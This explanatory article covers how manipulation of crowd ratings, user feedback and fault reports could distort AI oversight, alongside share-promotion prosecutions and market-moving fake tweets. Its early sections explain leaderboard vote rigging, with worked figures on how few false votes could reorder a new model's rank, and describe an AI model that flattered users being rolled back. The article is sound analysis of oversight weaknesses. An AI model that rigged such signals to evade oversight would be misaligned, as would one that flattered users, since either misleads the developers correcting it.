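# Manipulation of the crowd ratings and reports used to oversee AI

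## Crowd signals and how AI developers use them

A crowd signal is a measure that combines the votes, ratings, posts or reports of many people, most of them unknown to whoever uses it. Examples include a restaurant's average star rating and a count of the accounts praising a company's shares on a given morning. AI developers use crowd signals as part of oversight, which means finding out how their models behave and correcting that behaviour. Users put a popular chatbot into far more situations than any team of testers could think up, so people the developer doesn't know hold much of the evidence about how it behaves.

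Some of the strangers who rate AI models or report faults may have reasons to falsify what they send. Manipulation is deliberate input meant to move a crowd signal away from what honest participants would have produced. How much harm it could do depends on how the developer uses the signal. Developers train models on users' feedback, compare models by users' ratings, and learn of faults from users' reports after release.

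### Ratings that compare models

The best-known ratings come from Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two models answer it under hidden names, and the visitor picks the better answer, which counts as a pairwise vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names immediately after the vote, and only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking. On 22 November, the main text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

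No visitor sees all 427 models, and a model may owe its wins to weak opponents, so counting wins would not give a fair ranking. Arena instead gives each model a Bradley–Terry score, a strength rating fitted so that the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A) / 400))

Suppose A has 1,500 points and B has 1,400. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. Dividing 1 by 1.56 gives 0.64, so A should win about 64% of votes. Equal scores give 50%, and a 400-point gap gives 91%. Adding 100 points to every model's score would change no prediction, because only the gaps matter. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from the Elo system for rating chess players, and many people still call Arena's numbers Elo scores.

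A program calculates the scores by finding the set that makes the actual votes most probable under the formula. For two models, you can do this by hand. If A won 64 votes out of 100, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points. For hundreds of models, the program fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) exploited this property in simulations in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*.

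Developers advertise their Arena scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, the product page for a family of downloadable models, lists the score in the first row of its benchmark table. The largest model had 1,452 points in April 2026, compared with 1,365 for its predecessor. The formula predicts that voters would prefer the newer model about 62% of the time. Margins are much smaller at the top of the leaderboard. In November 2026, first place had 1,527 points and tenth place had 1,501, a gap at which the leader would be expected to win only 54% of votes. A fairly small amount of manipulation could therefore change the order of the models that people notice.

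For most of its history, Arena measured which answers users preferred, not whether models were safe. That began to change in October 2026, when Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) introduced a public "Alignment Index". The index uses data from users' real sessions with AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) to track failures that directly concern oversight, such as unauthorised actions and "deceptive completion".

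### Feedback that trains a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user feedback can enter training. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI has continued to use users' contributions in training since then. The GPT-5.6 system card, the document OpenAI published about the model's training and tests, lists information from users among the training data, along with material from the company's own trainers and researchers.

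Other crowds are paid. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes workers recruited through data-work platforms who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection means choosing the better of two answers, much as Arena's visitors do.

People cannot judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to judge answers in their place. They collect human choices between pairs of answers and adjust the reward model until it tends to score the chosen answer higher, commonly using the same Bradley–Terry relation between score gaps and choices. The reward model then scores new answers while the main model trains.

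False feedback is more worrying in training data than on a leaderboard, where a false vote distorts a score. A reward model can learn a general pattern from a false choice and apply it to answers that no person has looked at.

The two uses also overlap, since a visitor who rates a model may in the same visit provide data that helps shape its next version. Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site shares conversation data from those tests with the developers to help them improve the models.

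### Reports that reveal faults

In early March 2026 Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude Code, its programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes. First, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did. Then it introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Finally, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse.

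Neither staff use nor Anthropic's tests reproduced the problems at first. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of software tests. Anthropic credited the fixes to users who had sent reports through the tool's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

The early complaints were hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the same difficulty with an earlier set of faults, where the first reports came in early August but stood out only once they had become more frequent by the end of the month. If a real fault can take weeks to notice, a campaign of false complaints could presumably hide one, or send engineers looking for a fault that does not exist. Engineers can try to reproduce a reported fault and drop the report if they can't, but they have no similar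 way to check whether a voter really preferred the answer they chose.

### Manipulation, noise and bias

A crowd signal can be wrong even if nobody has manipulated it. Voters misread answers, click the wrong button, or choose more or less at random when two answers are equally good. This noise pushes scores in both directions and matters less as votes accumulate. Arena's policy is to collect at least 1,000 votes before listing a model. If a model has split 1,000 votes evenly with opponents of equal strength, the standard error of its score (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 11 points. After 100,000 votes, it is about 1 point.

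Manipulated votes all push the same way, so they do not cancel out. Adding 50 false wins to the 1,000 honest votes would raise the score by about 17 points, enough to move a model from tenth place to third on the November 2026 leaderboard. That rise is only one and a half standard errors, which chance produces quite often, so the score alone would be weak evidence of manipulation. The same 50 votes added to 50,000 honest ones would move the score by less than half a point. At least in this simplified case, new models with few votes are the most vulnerable.

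An unrepresentative crowd is a different problem, because every member may be answering carefully and truthfully. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people come to test models, with those from WildChat, a dataset gathered by giving people free use of a chatbot for everyday tasks. The Arena conversations were shorter and contained more edge cases and ill-defined requests. A ranking built on them could perfectly reflect the preferences of Arena's visitors and still mislead a hospital choosing a model, and collecting more votes from the same visitors would not fix this.

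Some biases are easy to correct once noticed. In May 2026 Arena found that voters in one format favoured the left-hand answer, and that models had an advantage when the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit. Arena can make these corrections because it knows which answer was on the left and which model wrote the earlier turns, but it has no similar record of which votes are dishonest.

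Honest preferences can also be harmful. OpenAI observed that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind users' praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in the conversations they read, users thanked the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. These users are honest about what they liked, but a developer who trains on their praise without checking what it was for may still get a model that flatters more or refuses less. Some of the praise in the Arena data came from people trying to coax a model past its safety rules. They wanted to influence the next reply, not the overall signal, so this is not manipulation in the sense used here, although it could affect a training set in much the same way.

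Manipulation differs from all of these in intent, which a table of votes doesn't record. An employee who votes for her company's model because she likes it leaves the same entry as a colleague who votes for it on instructions. Anyone looking for manipulation has to infer it from patterns across many votes or from evidence outside the voting system.

### Fake accounts

The easiest way to imitate a crowd is to use fake accounts, which one actor runs and presents as separate people. Computer scientists also call these Sybil accounts. They work against any system that counts each account as a person.

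Open participation makes that mistake hard to avoid. Anyone can vote on Arena as often as they like, which helps explain how it gathered nine million votes. But the operators of a website that doesn't check visitors' identities can see little more than accounts, devices and network addresses. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* reports about 53,000 votes from 19,000 unique IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) in the site's first three months. The number of addresses doesn't show how many people voted, because a whole office may share one address and one person may use dozens.

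Defences mostly work by increasing the accounts, actions and preparation a manipulator needs to move a signal by a given amount. A daily limit on votes per address, one of the measures that Min and colleagues discuss, forces a manipulator to find more addresses. If the models' names are hidden, the manipulator must first work out which model wrote which answer. Checking passports would make manipulation much harder still, but it would also drive away honest visitors, and those who stayed might be less representative. AI agents make manipulation easier if they can open accounts, write plausible prompts and vote without human involvement.

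### Oversight that does not rest on crowds

Most of the pre-release testing that developers describe does not depend on anonymous crowds. OpenAI lists evaluations on fixed sets of questions, hands-on trials by in-house experts, safety evaluations, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its failures. OpenAI turns to the crowd at the end, when a small number of users try the new version and the company looks at their ratings and habits. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI cites offline tests, attacks by internal and external testers, and automated red teaming.

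Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, including an automated behavioural audit, and brought in outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR. It trains its models towards the values set out in a written constitution. It judges the risks of biological weapons and hacking using tests designed for those dangers, so fake leaderboard votes could not change its conclusions.

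Crowd signals matter most for everyday behaviour, where a developer has few other ways to learn whether a model flatters people, whether it has become careless, or which of two versions people prefer. In these areas, they can outweigh better evidence. OpenAI released its April 2025 update on the strength of good ratings from test users, despite the doubts of some expert testers, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. It is harder to say how much crowd judgements shape a model through training. OpenAI acknowledges that the relative weighting of reward signals affects a model's behaviour, but its account of the update does not give the weights.

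The AI cases also tend to give little evidence of motive. A vote or a click doesn't show who gained from it or how much, and Min and colleagues rigged a copy of past votes to avoid contaminating the real ones. Share-price manipulation leaves a fuller record. In a pump and dump, someone talks up a share they already own and then sells to the people they have persuaded to buy. The posts are dated, brokers log the trades, and the profit is the difference between the buying and selling prices. Investigators can compare the three, which is why the share-price cases come first.

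## Share promotion on Twitter, Discord and WhatsApp, and the prosecutions

In December 2022 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against eight men who had built large followings by talking about shares online. They posted under names such as Zack Morris and Deity of Dips, and allegedly ran Atlas Trading, a free community for amateur traders on Discord. According to the Justice Department's *Eight Men Indicted for $114 Million Securities Fraud Scheme*, they had more than 1.5 million Twitter followers between them and made at least $114 million from January 2020 to April 2022 by misleading those followers. One of them, Daniel Knight, has pleaded guilty, and the other seven are presumed innocent.

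### How the Atlas Trading scheme allegedly worked

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, brought a civil suit alongside the criminal case. According to the SEC (2022), seven of the men presented themselves as successful traders, and Knight co-hosted a podcast that promoted many of them as experts. Prosecutors add that the men posted pictures of their profits and extravagant lifestyles. Once they had an audience, the SEC says, the men would buy a company's shares and then tell followers that they were buying, holding or adding to them, or name a price they expected the shares to reach. Followers bought too, and when the price or trading volume rose, the men sold without having disclosed that they planned to.

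Suppose a promoter buys 100,000 shares at $2 and posts a target of $5. Followers buy, and the price reaches $2.60. The promoter sells everything while the followers are still waiting for $5, and makes $60,000. The promoter can profit without the price getting near the target. The extra volume also makes the shares easier to sell, because someone trying to sell 100,000 shares of a little-traded company on a quiet day would push the price down before finishing.

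Most of the profit seems to have come from repeating the scheme many times. Dynamis, a law firm on the defence side, counts nearly 400 alleged episodes, which gives an average profit of just under $300,000 each. The SEC estimates the total profit at about $100 million, less than the prosecutors' estimate. Neither total measures what followers lost, because many people outside the scheme were trading the same shares.

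Investigators could show that a post was false by comparing it with the author's trades. If a trader writes "holding" at 10:05 but his broker's records show him selling from 10:02 to 10:20, the post misled its readers, whatever he thought of the company. The SEC's investigation began with a referral from its examinations staff. The agency's market-abuse specialists then worked with its economists and market analysts, and with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers.

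Logs are less useful for showing what the men wanted their followers to believe. Private conversations can show this, and court filings refer to a remark that one defendant allegedly made in a private voice chat. Matlock writes in *Case Status*, a page on his own website, that the filings attribute the remark to a defendant who later pleaded guilty, and that Matlock himself and most of the other defendants were not in the chat. If that is right, the remark may be good evidence about the people who were there but is weak evidence about the rest.

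### Losing information and losing money

*$114M Discord Stock Case Tossed Ahead Of Jury Trial* (Marfin, 2024) reported that Judge Andrew Hanen dismissed the 21-count indictment in March 2024, two weeks before the jury trial was due to start. Hanen found that the conduct in the indictment, even if it all happened, was not the crime that prosecutors had charged, but he did not find that the posts were honest.

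He relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Ciminelli v. United States*. Ciminelli's construction company had paid a lobbyist to help it win state-funded work. Prosecutors argued that the scheme had deprived the victim of valuable information it needed to decide how to use its assets. Lawyers call this the right-to-control theory because it treats control over one's assets as a kind of property. The Court rejected the theory, holding that the federal fraud laws protect traditional property such as money, but not useful information.

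Hanen thought the Atlas indictment had the same flaw. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meme-Stock Influencers Get Securities Fraud Indictment Dismissed* (2024), he faulted prosecutors for not alleging that investors had been harmed "because of" the deceit, or that the men had targeted anyone's traditional property. In Dynamis's summary, he regarded followers' losses as incidental and noted that some followers might have made money. That is plausible, since anyone who bought early and sold before the promoters did would have gained.

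A commentator on the legal site JD Supra called the ruling "a stunning expansion" of *Ciminelli*, because promoters had been talking up shares and selling them for decades, through newsletters and telephone sales rooms, and prosecutors had treated this as ordinary securities fraud. Hanen refused to suspend the dismissal, and the government appealed.

While the two sides waited, the Supreme Court decided *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). Kousisis had won contracts from a state transport department by promising to subcontract some of the work to a disadvantaged business, which he then used only as a front. He argued that he had not intended to leave the state any poorer. The Court held that a person who lies to get someone's money commits fraud even if he gives something of equal value in return, a theory known as fraudulent inducement.

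Both theories can describe the same event, but they differ in what prosecutors say the liar was trying to obtain. If the Atlas followers lost only the knowledge that the promoters planned to sell, *Ciminelli* protects the defendants. But if the promoters used false posts to get followers to hand over money for shares, *Kousisis* applies.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, took the second view in *United States v. Constantinescu* on 2 October 2025. Judge Kurt Engelhardt wrote that the indictment describes followers parting with money because of misrepresentations. It did not matter that the followers had received shares worth the market price at that moment, or that the promoters wanted profit and had no particular wish to hurt anyone. The promoters' gains also did not have to be the same money that the followers lost. This matters on a stock exchange, where a follower's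 payment goes to whichever seller the exchange matches.

The distinction could also matter for falsified AI ratings. Rigging a public ranking of models deprives readers of accurate information, which is not enough for federal fraud under *Ciminelli*. If a company used the rigged ranking to win a paying customer, and the ranking mattered to the customer's decision, its conduct would be much closer to that in *Kousisis*.

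The appeal judges had to assume that all the allegations were true, so the government still has to prove them. The defendants conceded for the appeal that the indictment adequately alleges deception, but Matlock plans to contest the deception claim at trial. He argues that phrases like "holding" and "$10+ IMO" (in my opinion) describe a trader, not a company, and so cannot be material (important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision). He also says prosecutors told the appeal judges that someone who publicly calls a share "worth a ton" and then sells it would not face a felony charge.

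He has a point about price targets, because an optimistic guess is hard to prove false. A claim to be holding a stock is easier to check. It also seems likely to matter to people copying a successful trader, who would want to know if he was selling. But a trader can write "holding" sincerely and change his mind an hour later, so prosecutors will probably have to rely more on the pattern across many episodes than on any single post.

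The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Edward Constantinescu et al*, updated in November 2025, lists the case as pending in the trial court. Hanen has since withdrawn, according to Matlock, and as of April 2026 his replacement, Judge Alfred Bennett, had set no trial date. The SEC's suit against the eight seeks injunctions, repayment of profits and penalties. The agency also sued a ninth promoter, Francis Sabo, who allegedly made over $1 million. The SEC (2023) announced that Sabo agreed in May 2023 to an injunction against future violations, with the amount he would pay to be decided later. He also faced criminal charges.

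### Group chats run from abroad

The Atlas defendants lived in the United States and posted under names their followers knew. In more recent cases, the organisers are mostly overseas, and buyers often don't know who they are listening to. Prosecutors call some of these schemes "ramp and dump", another term for pump and dump.

On 30 June 2026 federal prosecutors in New York filed two suits to keep $19.5 million in cash and shares that the government had seized. The Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney Announces Recovery Of $19.5 Million For Victims* sets out the allegations, which no court has yet tested. The first suit concerns CTRL Group, a small Hong Kong marketing company that listed on Nasdaq in January 2025. In late May and early June that year, accounts on X, Reddit and other platforms began posting hundreds of identical comments about its shares, with links to a Discord group that claimed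 to offer investment advice.

According to the Justice Department's *Verified Civil Complaint for Forfeiture* (2026), CTRL Group's shares closed at $4.90 on 2 June and $32.90 on 3 June. They reached $54.91 on 4 June and had fallen to $5.76 by the close on 6 June, after the promotion stopped. The company had published no news that could explain these price changes.

CTRL's share price was easy to move because the shares were thinly traded. That spring, only about 17,000 changed hands on an average day, and the public had bought just over 4 million in the initial offering. On 3 June, 44 million traded, about eleven times the number the public had bought in the offering. A new model on a leaderboard is vulnerable in much the same way because it has received few votes.

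Ten brokerage accounts belonging to people in China and Hong Kong sold about 1.07 million CTRL shares for $12 million, making a profit of about $6.3 million. Most had bought in the first weeks after the company listed. One account bought 101,756 shares in February and March, sold them all on 5 June for a profit of $398,379, and traded no other stock that year. The account holders were supposedly unconnected, but login records showed that eight of the ten accounts shared an internet connection or a computer with at least one other. Prosecutors say schemers split their trading this way to make interest in a share look widespread and to avoid drawing attention to any single account.

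About 78 million shares changed hands over the three days, so these accounts can explain only a small part of the trading. The other traders may have been day traders, deceived investors or undiscovered members of the scheme. In the complaint, prosecutors do not identify who wrote the posts.

The second suit concerns Dreamland, a Hong Kong events company whose shares had closed between $0.57 and $2.36 all year. On 13 May 2026, while posts promoted the stock as a "short squeeze" (a rapid rise when traders who have bet against a share must buy it back), the price reached $30. It closed at $0.80 the next day. Around the same time, someone used a financial adviser's stolen login to get into three clients' accounts and tried to buy $22.9 million of Dreamland shares. The broker appears to have cancelled all those purchases. Meanwhile, a Cayman Islands fund that had bought its shares directly from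 Dreamland sold about 1.5 million of them for $17.7 million.

The scheme alleged in a complaint that the SEC filed on 8 December 2026 is harder to spot than stolen accounts or identical posts. According to *SEC Charges Seventeen Individuals in Alleged Ramp-and-Dump Schemes* (Amyot, 2026), online advertisements led investors to WhatsApp "investment clubs", where strangers posed as investment professionals. They first told members to buy and quickly sell well-known shares, which built trust at little risk. Then they told members to buy and hold shares in one of ten small companies, mostly based in Asia, in which the defendants had already accumulated large positions. Members bought at the same time without realising that they were creating the demand, and the defendants sold to them. The SEC puts investors' losses at hundreds of millions of dollars. The same day, the SEC (2026) announced a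 series of cross-border actions against 26 individuals and 8 entities.

The timing of the club members' purchases exposed the scheme. A check for fake accounts would not have flagged any of the members, because they were real people spending their own money. A search for the supposed advisers' credentials might not have helped either. In November 2025, a grand jury charged a man with helping to file false adviser forms with the SEC for at least ten shell companies, according to the Justice Department's *Hong Kong Businessman Indicted* (2025). The schemers allegedly used at least two of those companies to attract investors through social media and WhatsApp.

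### Recovering the money and reaching the organisers

Authorities have had more success tracing the proceeds of share manipulation than catching the organisers. A manipulator who profits from a share has to sell it through a broker, and the money sits for a while in a named account. The government can bring a civil forfeiture suit against the money itself, and the suit can proceed while the organisers are out of reach. False votes for an AI model may produce no such proceeds to seize.

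The largest recovery came from China Liberal, which claimed to provide educational services. From November 2024 to February 2025, people in China allegedly posed as American investment advisers and promoted its shares. Prosecutors filed a forfeiture suit on 20 March 2025, and in May a judge awarded the government about $214 million to return to victims, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney's Office in Chicago Obtains Forfeiture of $214 Million*. For comparison, the whole company had a market value of about $71 million on 23 December 2024, according to the Justice Department (2025).

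The CTRL case went more slowly. Between 4 and 11 June 2025, six of the ten accounts sent about $8.3 million to banks in China and Hong Kong. Their broker did not freeze the accounts until February 2026, more than eight months after the spike. One account that had sent $2,039,000 had $3,040 left. The government still seized $10.3 million, most of it from five accounts whose holders had left large balances. In the Dreamland case, the government took about a month to seize some $9.3 million in cash and shares, roughly half the value of the fund's sales.

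Even a month is too slow to protect investors. Dreamland rose and collapsed within two days, so somebody who bought at $25 needed help that afternoon. The only defence fast enough in these cases was the broker's cancellation of purchases from the hacked accounts, which may have spared the clients most of $22.9 million in losses. This worked because the orders were unauthorised, and a broker has no such reason to cancel an order from a customer who wants the shares, even mistakenly.

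The SEC can also suspend trading in a share, and did so 13 times over suspected manipulation of Asia-based companies in the year to September 2026 (SEC, 2026). A suspension stops the organisers from selling any shares they still hold and new victims from buying. It also prevents people who have already bought from selling, and it achieves little once the organisers have sold. It seems best suited to schemes that build over weeks, as the one involving China Liberal allegedly did.

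The organisers are harder to reach. Prosecutors charged seven people from Malaysia and Taiwan over China Liberal, but none of them was in custody when the court awarded the $214 million. In September 2025 the SEC set up a Cross-Border Task Force, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described as the first major initiative under a new enforcement director. The task force also examines the auditors and underwriters who help foreign companies sell shares in the United States. Examining these firms makes sense because they have businesses to lose and are easier to find than an anonymous administrator of a WhatsApp group.

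Insiders can fill gaps in the records, but there is little evidence that they have done so here. Knight pleaded guilty in March 2023, about three months after the indictment became public. Without a trial, there is no way to tell how much his account would add to the posts and the broker's logs. Sabo's settlement did not set the amount he would pay, and the other Atlas defendants have shown that a well-funded defence can delay a case for years.

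The SEC's civil cases have a better record in court, partly because the SEC does not have to prove them beyond reasonable doubt. In June 2026 a New York judge refused a new trial to a penny-stock trader whom a court had found liable for a $2.5 million fraud (Law360, *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial*). Scalping here means recommending a share while secretly planning to sell it, much the same conduct as in the Atlas allegations. But civil cases can be very slow too. In February 2026 an appeal court largely upheld an SEC victory over a Canadian-led group that had run its schemes from 2010 to 2019 (InvestmentNews, *First Circuit ruling backs SEC's billion‑dollar micro‑cap crackdown*, 2026).

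Some victims get money back. In its 2026 financial year, the SEC returned about $731 million to more than 250,000 investors, an average of less than $3,000 each. That total covers every kind of violation, not just manipulation. It is less clear whether enforcement deters new schemes. The Dreamland spike came eight months after the SEC announced its task force, and almost a year after the government won the $214 million from China Liberal.

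## False posts from trusted accounts that moved markets

On 23 April 2013, a single false tweet moved the whole American stock market, whereas the people promoting CTRL Group used hundreds of posts to move one thinly traded share. Hackers had just taken over the account of the Associated Press (AP), one of the world's best-known news agencies, and used it to post the tweet. Share prices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes, before most people could have found out whether the news was true.

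### The Associated Press tweet

The hackers claimed that there had been two explosions at the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. They sent the tweet at 1:07:50 pm New York time, according to Fortune (2013). Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told the magazine that high-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, began reacting about 15 seconds later.

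The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, was at about 1,578 when the tweet appeared. *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013) reported that it had dropped to 1,563.03 by 1:10, a fall of 0.95%. The index regained the loss within three minutes and closed the day at 1,578.78. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 143 points, also about 1%, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013).

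Within 60 seconds of the tweet, several users were asking whether it was true, according to research cited in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022). In the same minute, subscribers to Storyful, a service that verifies social-media posts, learned that it was a hoax, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *False tweet sinks stock market. Is anyone checking this stuff?* Dataminr, which scans Twitter for investors, sent its warning at 1:11, when prices were already recovering (Carrier Management, 2013). The Associated Press (2013) issued a denial at 1:12.

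Headlines put the damage at about $136 billion. International Business Times explains the figure as a 0.93% fall in an index worth about $14.6 trillion. This greatly overstates what people lost, because it includes shares that nobody sold during the fall. The people who lost money were those who sold near the bottom, some of them automatically through stop-loss orders, which many investors use to instruct their broker to sell if the price drops to a set level. For example, an investor with 1,000 shares at $100 and a stop-loss at $99.20 might have sold at $99.10. If the price was back at $100 a few minutes later, the investor had lost $900.

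The hackers' motive seems to have been political. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed the attack, and in 2016 US prosecutors unsealed charges against two alleged members, Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar. The Justice Department's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* describes a campaign in support of the Syrian government and doesn't mention any trading on the tweet. Antipov (2026) reported on 1 November, in *Хакер «взорвал» Белый дом одним твитом и за минуты обрушил рынок*, that a member of the group had been sentenced, more than 13 years after the tweet.

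### What the trading programs did

By 2013 some trading firms were using programs to read the news. Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold a service that tagged individual words in their articles with numbers for how positive or negative they were. A customer's program added up the numbers to get a sentiment score for the text and could trade on the result. A sentence about explosions and an injured president would get a very low score whether or not it was true.

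Experts disagreed about whether a program like this started the fall. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, blamed one that searched for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House", but regulators had not identified the firm behind it. Hunsader thought people had sold first, because 15 seconds is a very long time for trading programs, most of which respond within milliseconds. In The TRADE's *Don’t make a hash of it!*, Richard Brown also attributed the fall to human readers, but he ran Thomson Reuters' automated news business and so had a product to defend.

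Hunsader's timing is the best evidence on either side, but it does not rule out a program that waited for several matching tweets before it sold. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* argues that trading firms' secrecy about their algorithms and the speed of the crash make it difficult to say what caused what.

It is clearer how programs could have made the fall worse without reading the tweet. Once prices dropped, programs that follow price movements probably joined the selling, and stop-loss orders added to it. At the same time, firms that normally stand ready to buy cancelled their orders, so each sale pushed the price down further.

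Some people withdrew too. Paul Sacks, a gold trader, told Reuters that he pulled all his bids and offers when the gold price began "acting a little weird", according to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013). This was sensible for him, but if many traders do the same, the market has few buyers left.

### The false Bitcoin announcement

At 4:11 pm on 9 January 2024, hackers who had taken over the SEC's X account falsely announced that the agency had approved Bitcoin exchange-traded funds, which hold Bitcoin and trade like shares. According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*, Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC corrected the post.

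According to the SEC's timeline (2024), staff first denied the news at 4:26 from the account of the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, and posted a correction on the hijacked account at 4:42. For part of the time in between, the two official accounts contradicted each other. The SEC publishes its decisions on its website before it mentions them on social media, so a trader who checked the website at 4:12 would have had good reason to doubt the post.

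The hackers took control of the phone number linked to the account and used it to reset the password. X had switched off the account's extra login check in July 2023 at the request of SEC staff, who were having trouble logging in, and it stayed off until after the attack.

Eric Council Jr., a 26-year-old from Alabama, took over the phone number on the group's behalf by impersonating someone else. He admitted receiving about $50,000 for this kind of work, and in February 2025 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit aggravated identity theft. That May, Judge Amy Berman Jackson sentenced him to 14 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $50,000. Prosecutors had asked for two years, according to *Cybersecurity* (2025), a post on the legal site TheCorporateCounsel.net.

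Prosecutors say the group wanted to manipulate the price of Bitcoin, but when they announced Council's sentence they named none of his partners and gave no figure for trading gains. They could convict him without showing any, because he had used a false identity to take over somebody's phone number. The Atlas Trading promoters posted from their own accounts, so prosecutors in that case have to prove that the posts themselves were fraudulent.

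Hijackers still use trusted accounts this way. In October 2026, Fox News' *Why verified social media accounts can still lead you into a scam* reported that someone had taken over Microsoft's X account, which has more than 13 million followers, to promote a cryptocurrency pump and dump.

### A tariff headline with no known author

In April 2025, false posts moved markets without anyone hijacking an account, and possibly without anyone lying. Share prices had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 am on 7 April, a Fox News host asked Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered that the president would decide what he was going to decide.

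Czopek (2025) reported in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* that share prices began climbing at 10:09. At 10:11 Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers, posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. Two minutes later, an anonymous account called Walter Bloomberg, which had 850,000 followers and no connection to the Bloomberg news service, posted the same claim.

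By 10:15 a presenter on the business channel CNBC was reading the headline aloud while a colleague said they were still looking for its source, according to CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025). CNBC then put the headline on screen, and Reuters sent it out at 10:19, citing CNBC. At 10:33 CNBC reported that the White House had called the headline "fake news", and prices fell back.

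NPR reported that the stock market's value swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. Fortune (2025) reported that the S&P 500 rose by over 7%, but the headline may not explain the whole rise, because prices had begun to recover from their early lows before it spread.

The origin of the headline is unknown. Hammer Capital's owner said trading desks were already sending it around at 10:09, which would fit the timing of the price rise. The owner also said publicly that they had traded on the swing, according to NBC News. That gives them a possible motive, but it doesn't show that they invented the headline or knew it was false. Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day delay to some tariffs for every country except China.

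### How copies came to look like confirmation

The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told *The Wall Street Journal* that they had found the headline in another account's post and judged it credible "given the market movement". But the market was probably rising because other people had seen the same headline. CNBC's presenters then looked for an explanation for the rise and found the headline. An employee added it to the screen, wrongly believing that someone had confirmed it, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. Both X accounts later said they had first seen the news on Reuters, although Reuters published it several minutes after they did.

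Anyone who counts copies of a report as separate reports will be far too confident that it is true. Suppose a surprising headline has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and each source is five times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 9, which is a probability of about 36%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 125, which raises the probability to about 93%. If the second and third sources only copied the first, the probability is still about 36%.

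People believed the AP hackers without hearing the claim repeatedly. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (D'Errico, Stefani and colleagues, 2014) uses the episode to motivate a model in which traders revise their opinions by averaging those of others, giving more weight to the people they trust. For example, a trader might give AP 90% of the weight and divide the remaining 10% equally among 100 strangers. If AP reports an explosion and all the strangers deny it, the trader is still 90% convinced. Someone who controlled 50 of the strangers could move the trader's belief by only five percentage points, so taking over AP's account would be far more effective.

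The same trade-off applies to reports about AI models. A developer could protect itself against fake accounts by giving more weight to reports from testers it knows, but each of those testers' accounts would then be more valuable to a hijacker.

### Checking, waiting and pausing

A second channel can expose a false report quickly if it doesn't depend on the first. Jonathan Corpina, a trader on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, phoned a client who worked two blocks from the White House. The client was looking at the building and could see nothing wrong. Rogow describes firms whose programs checked other verified accounts, the locations of tweets and broader market moves, and automatically stopped trading when none of these confirmed AP's report. These firms avoided the crash, but the same checks would have slowed them down in a real attack.

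Waiting also helps, although it is hard to know how long to wait. The first official denial took about four minutes in the AP case and 15 minutes in the SEC case. The White House's denial of the tariff headline reached CNBC's viewers 22 minutes after Hammer Capital's post. A program that always waited five minutes would have seen the denial before acting only in the AP case.

Traders may also have good reason not to wait for confirmation. Suppose that selling late on true news would cost a trader 5%, while selling on false news would cost 1%. If p is the chance that the news is true, selling at once is better when 5p > 1 − p, or when p is above one in six. A trader can therefore think a report is probably false and still be right to sell. If thousands of traders make the same calculation, the price falls even if few of them believe the news.

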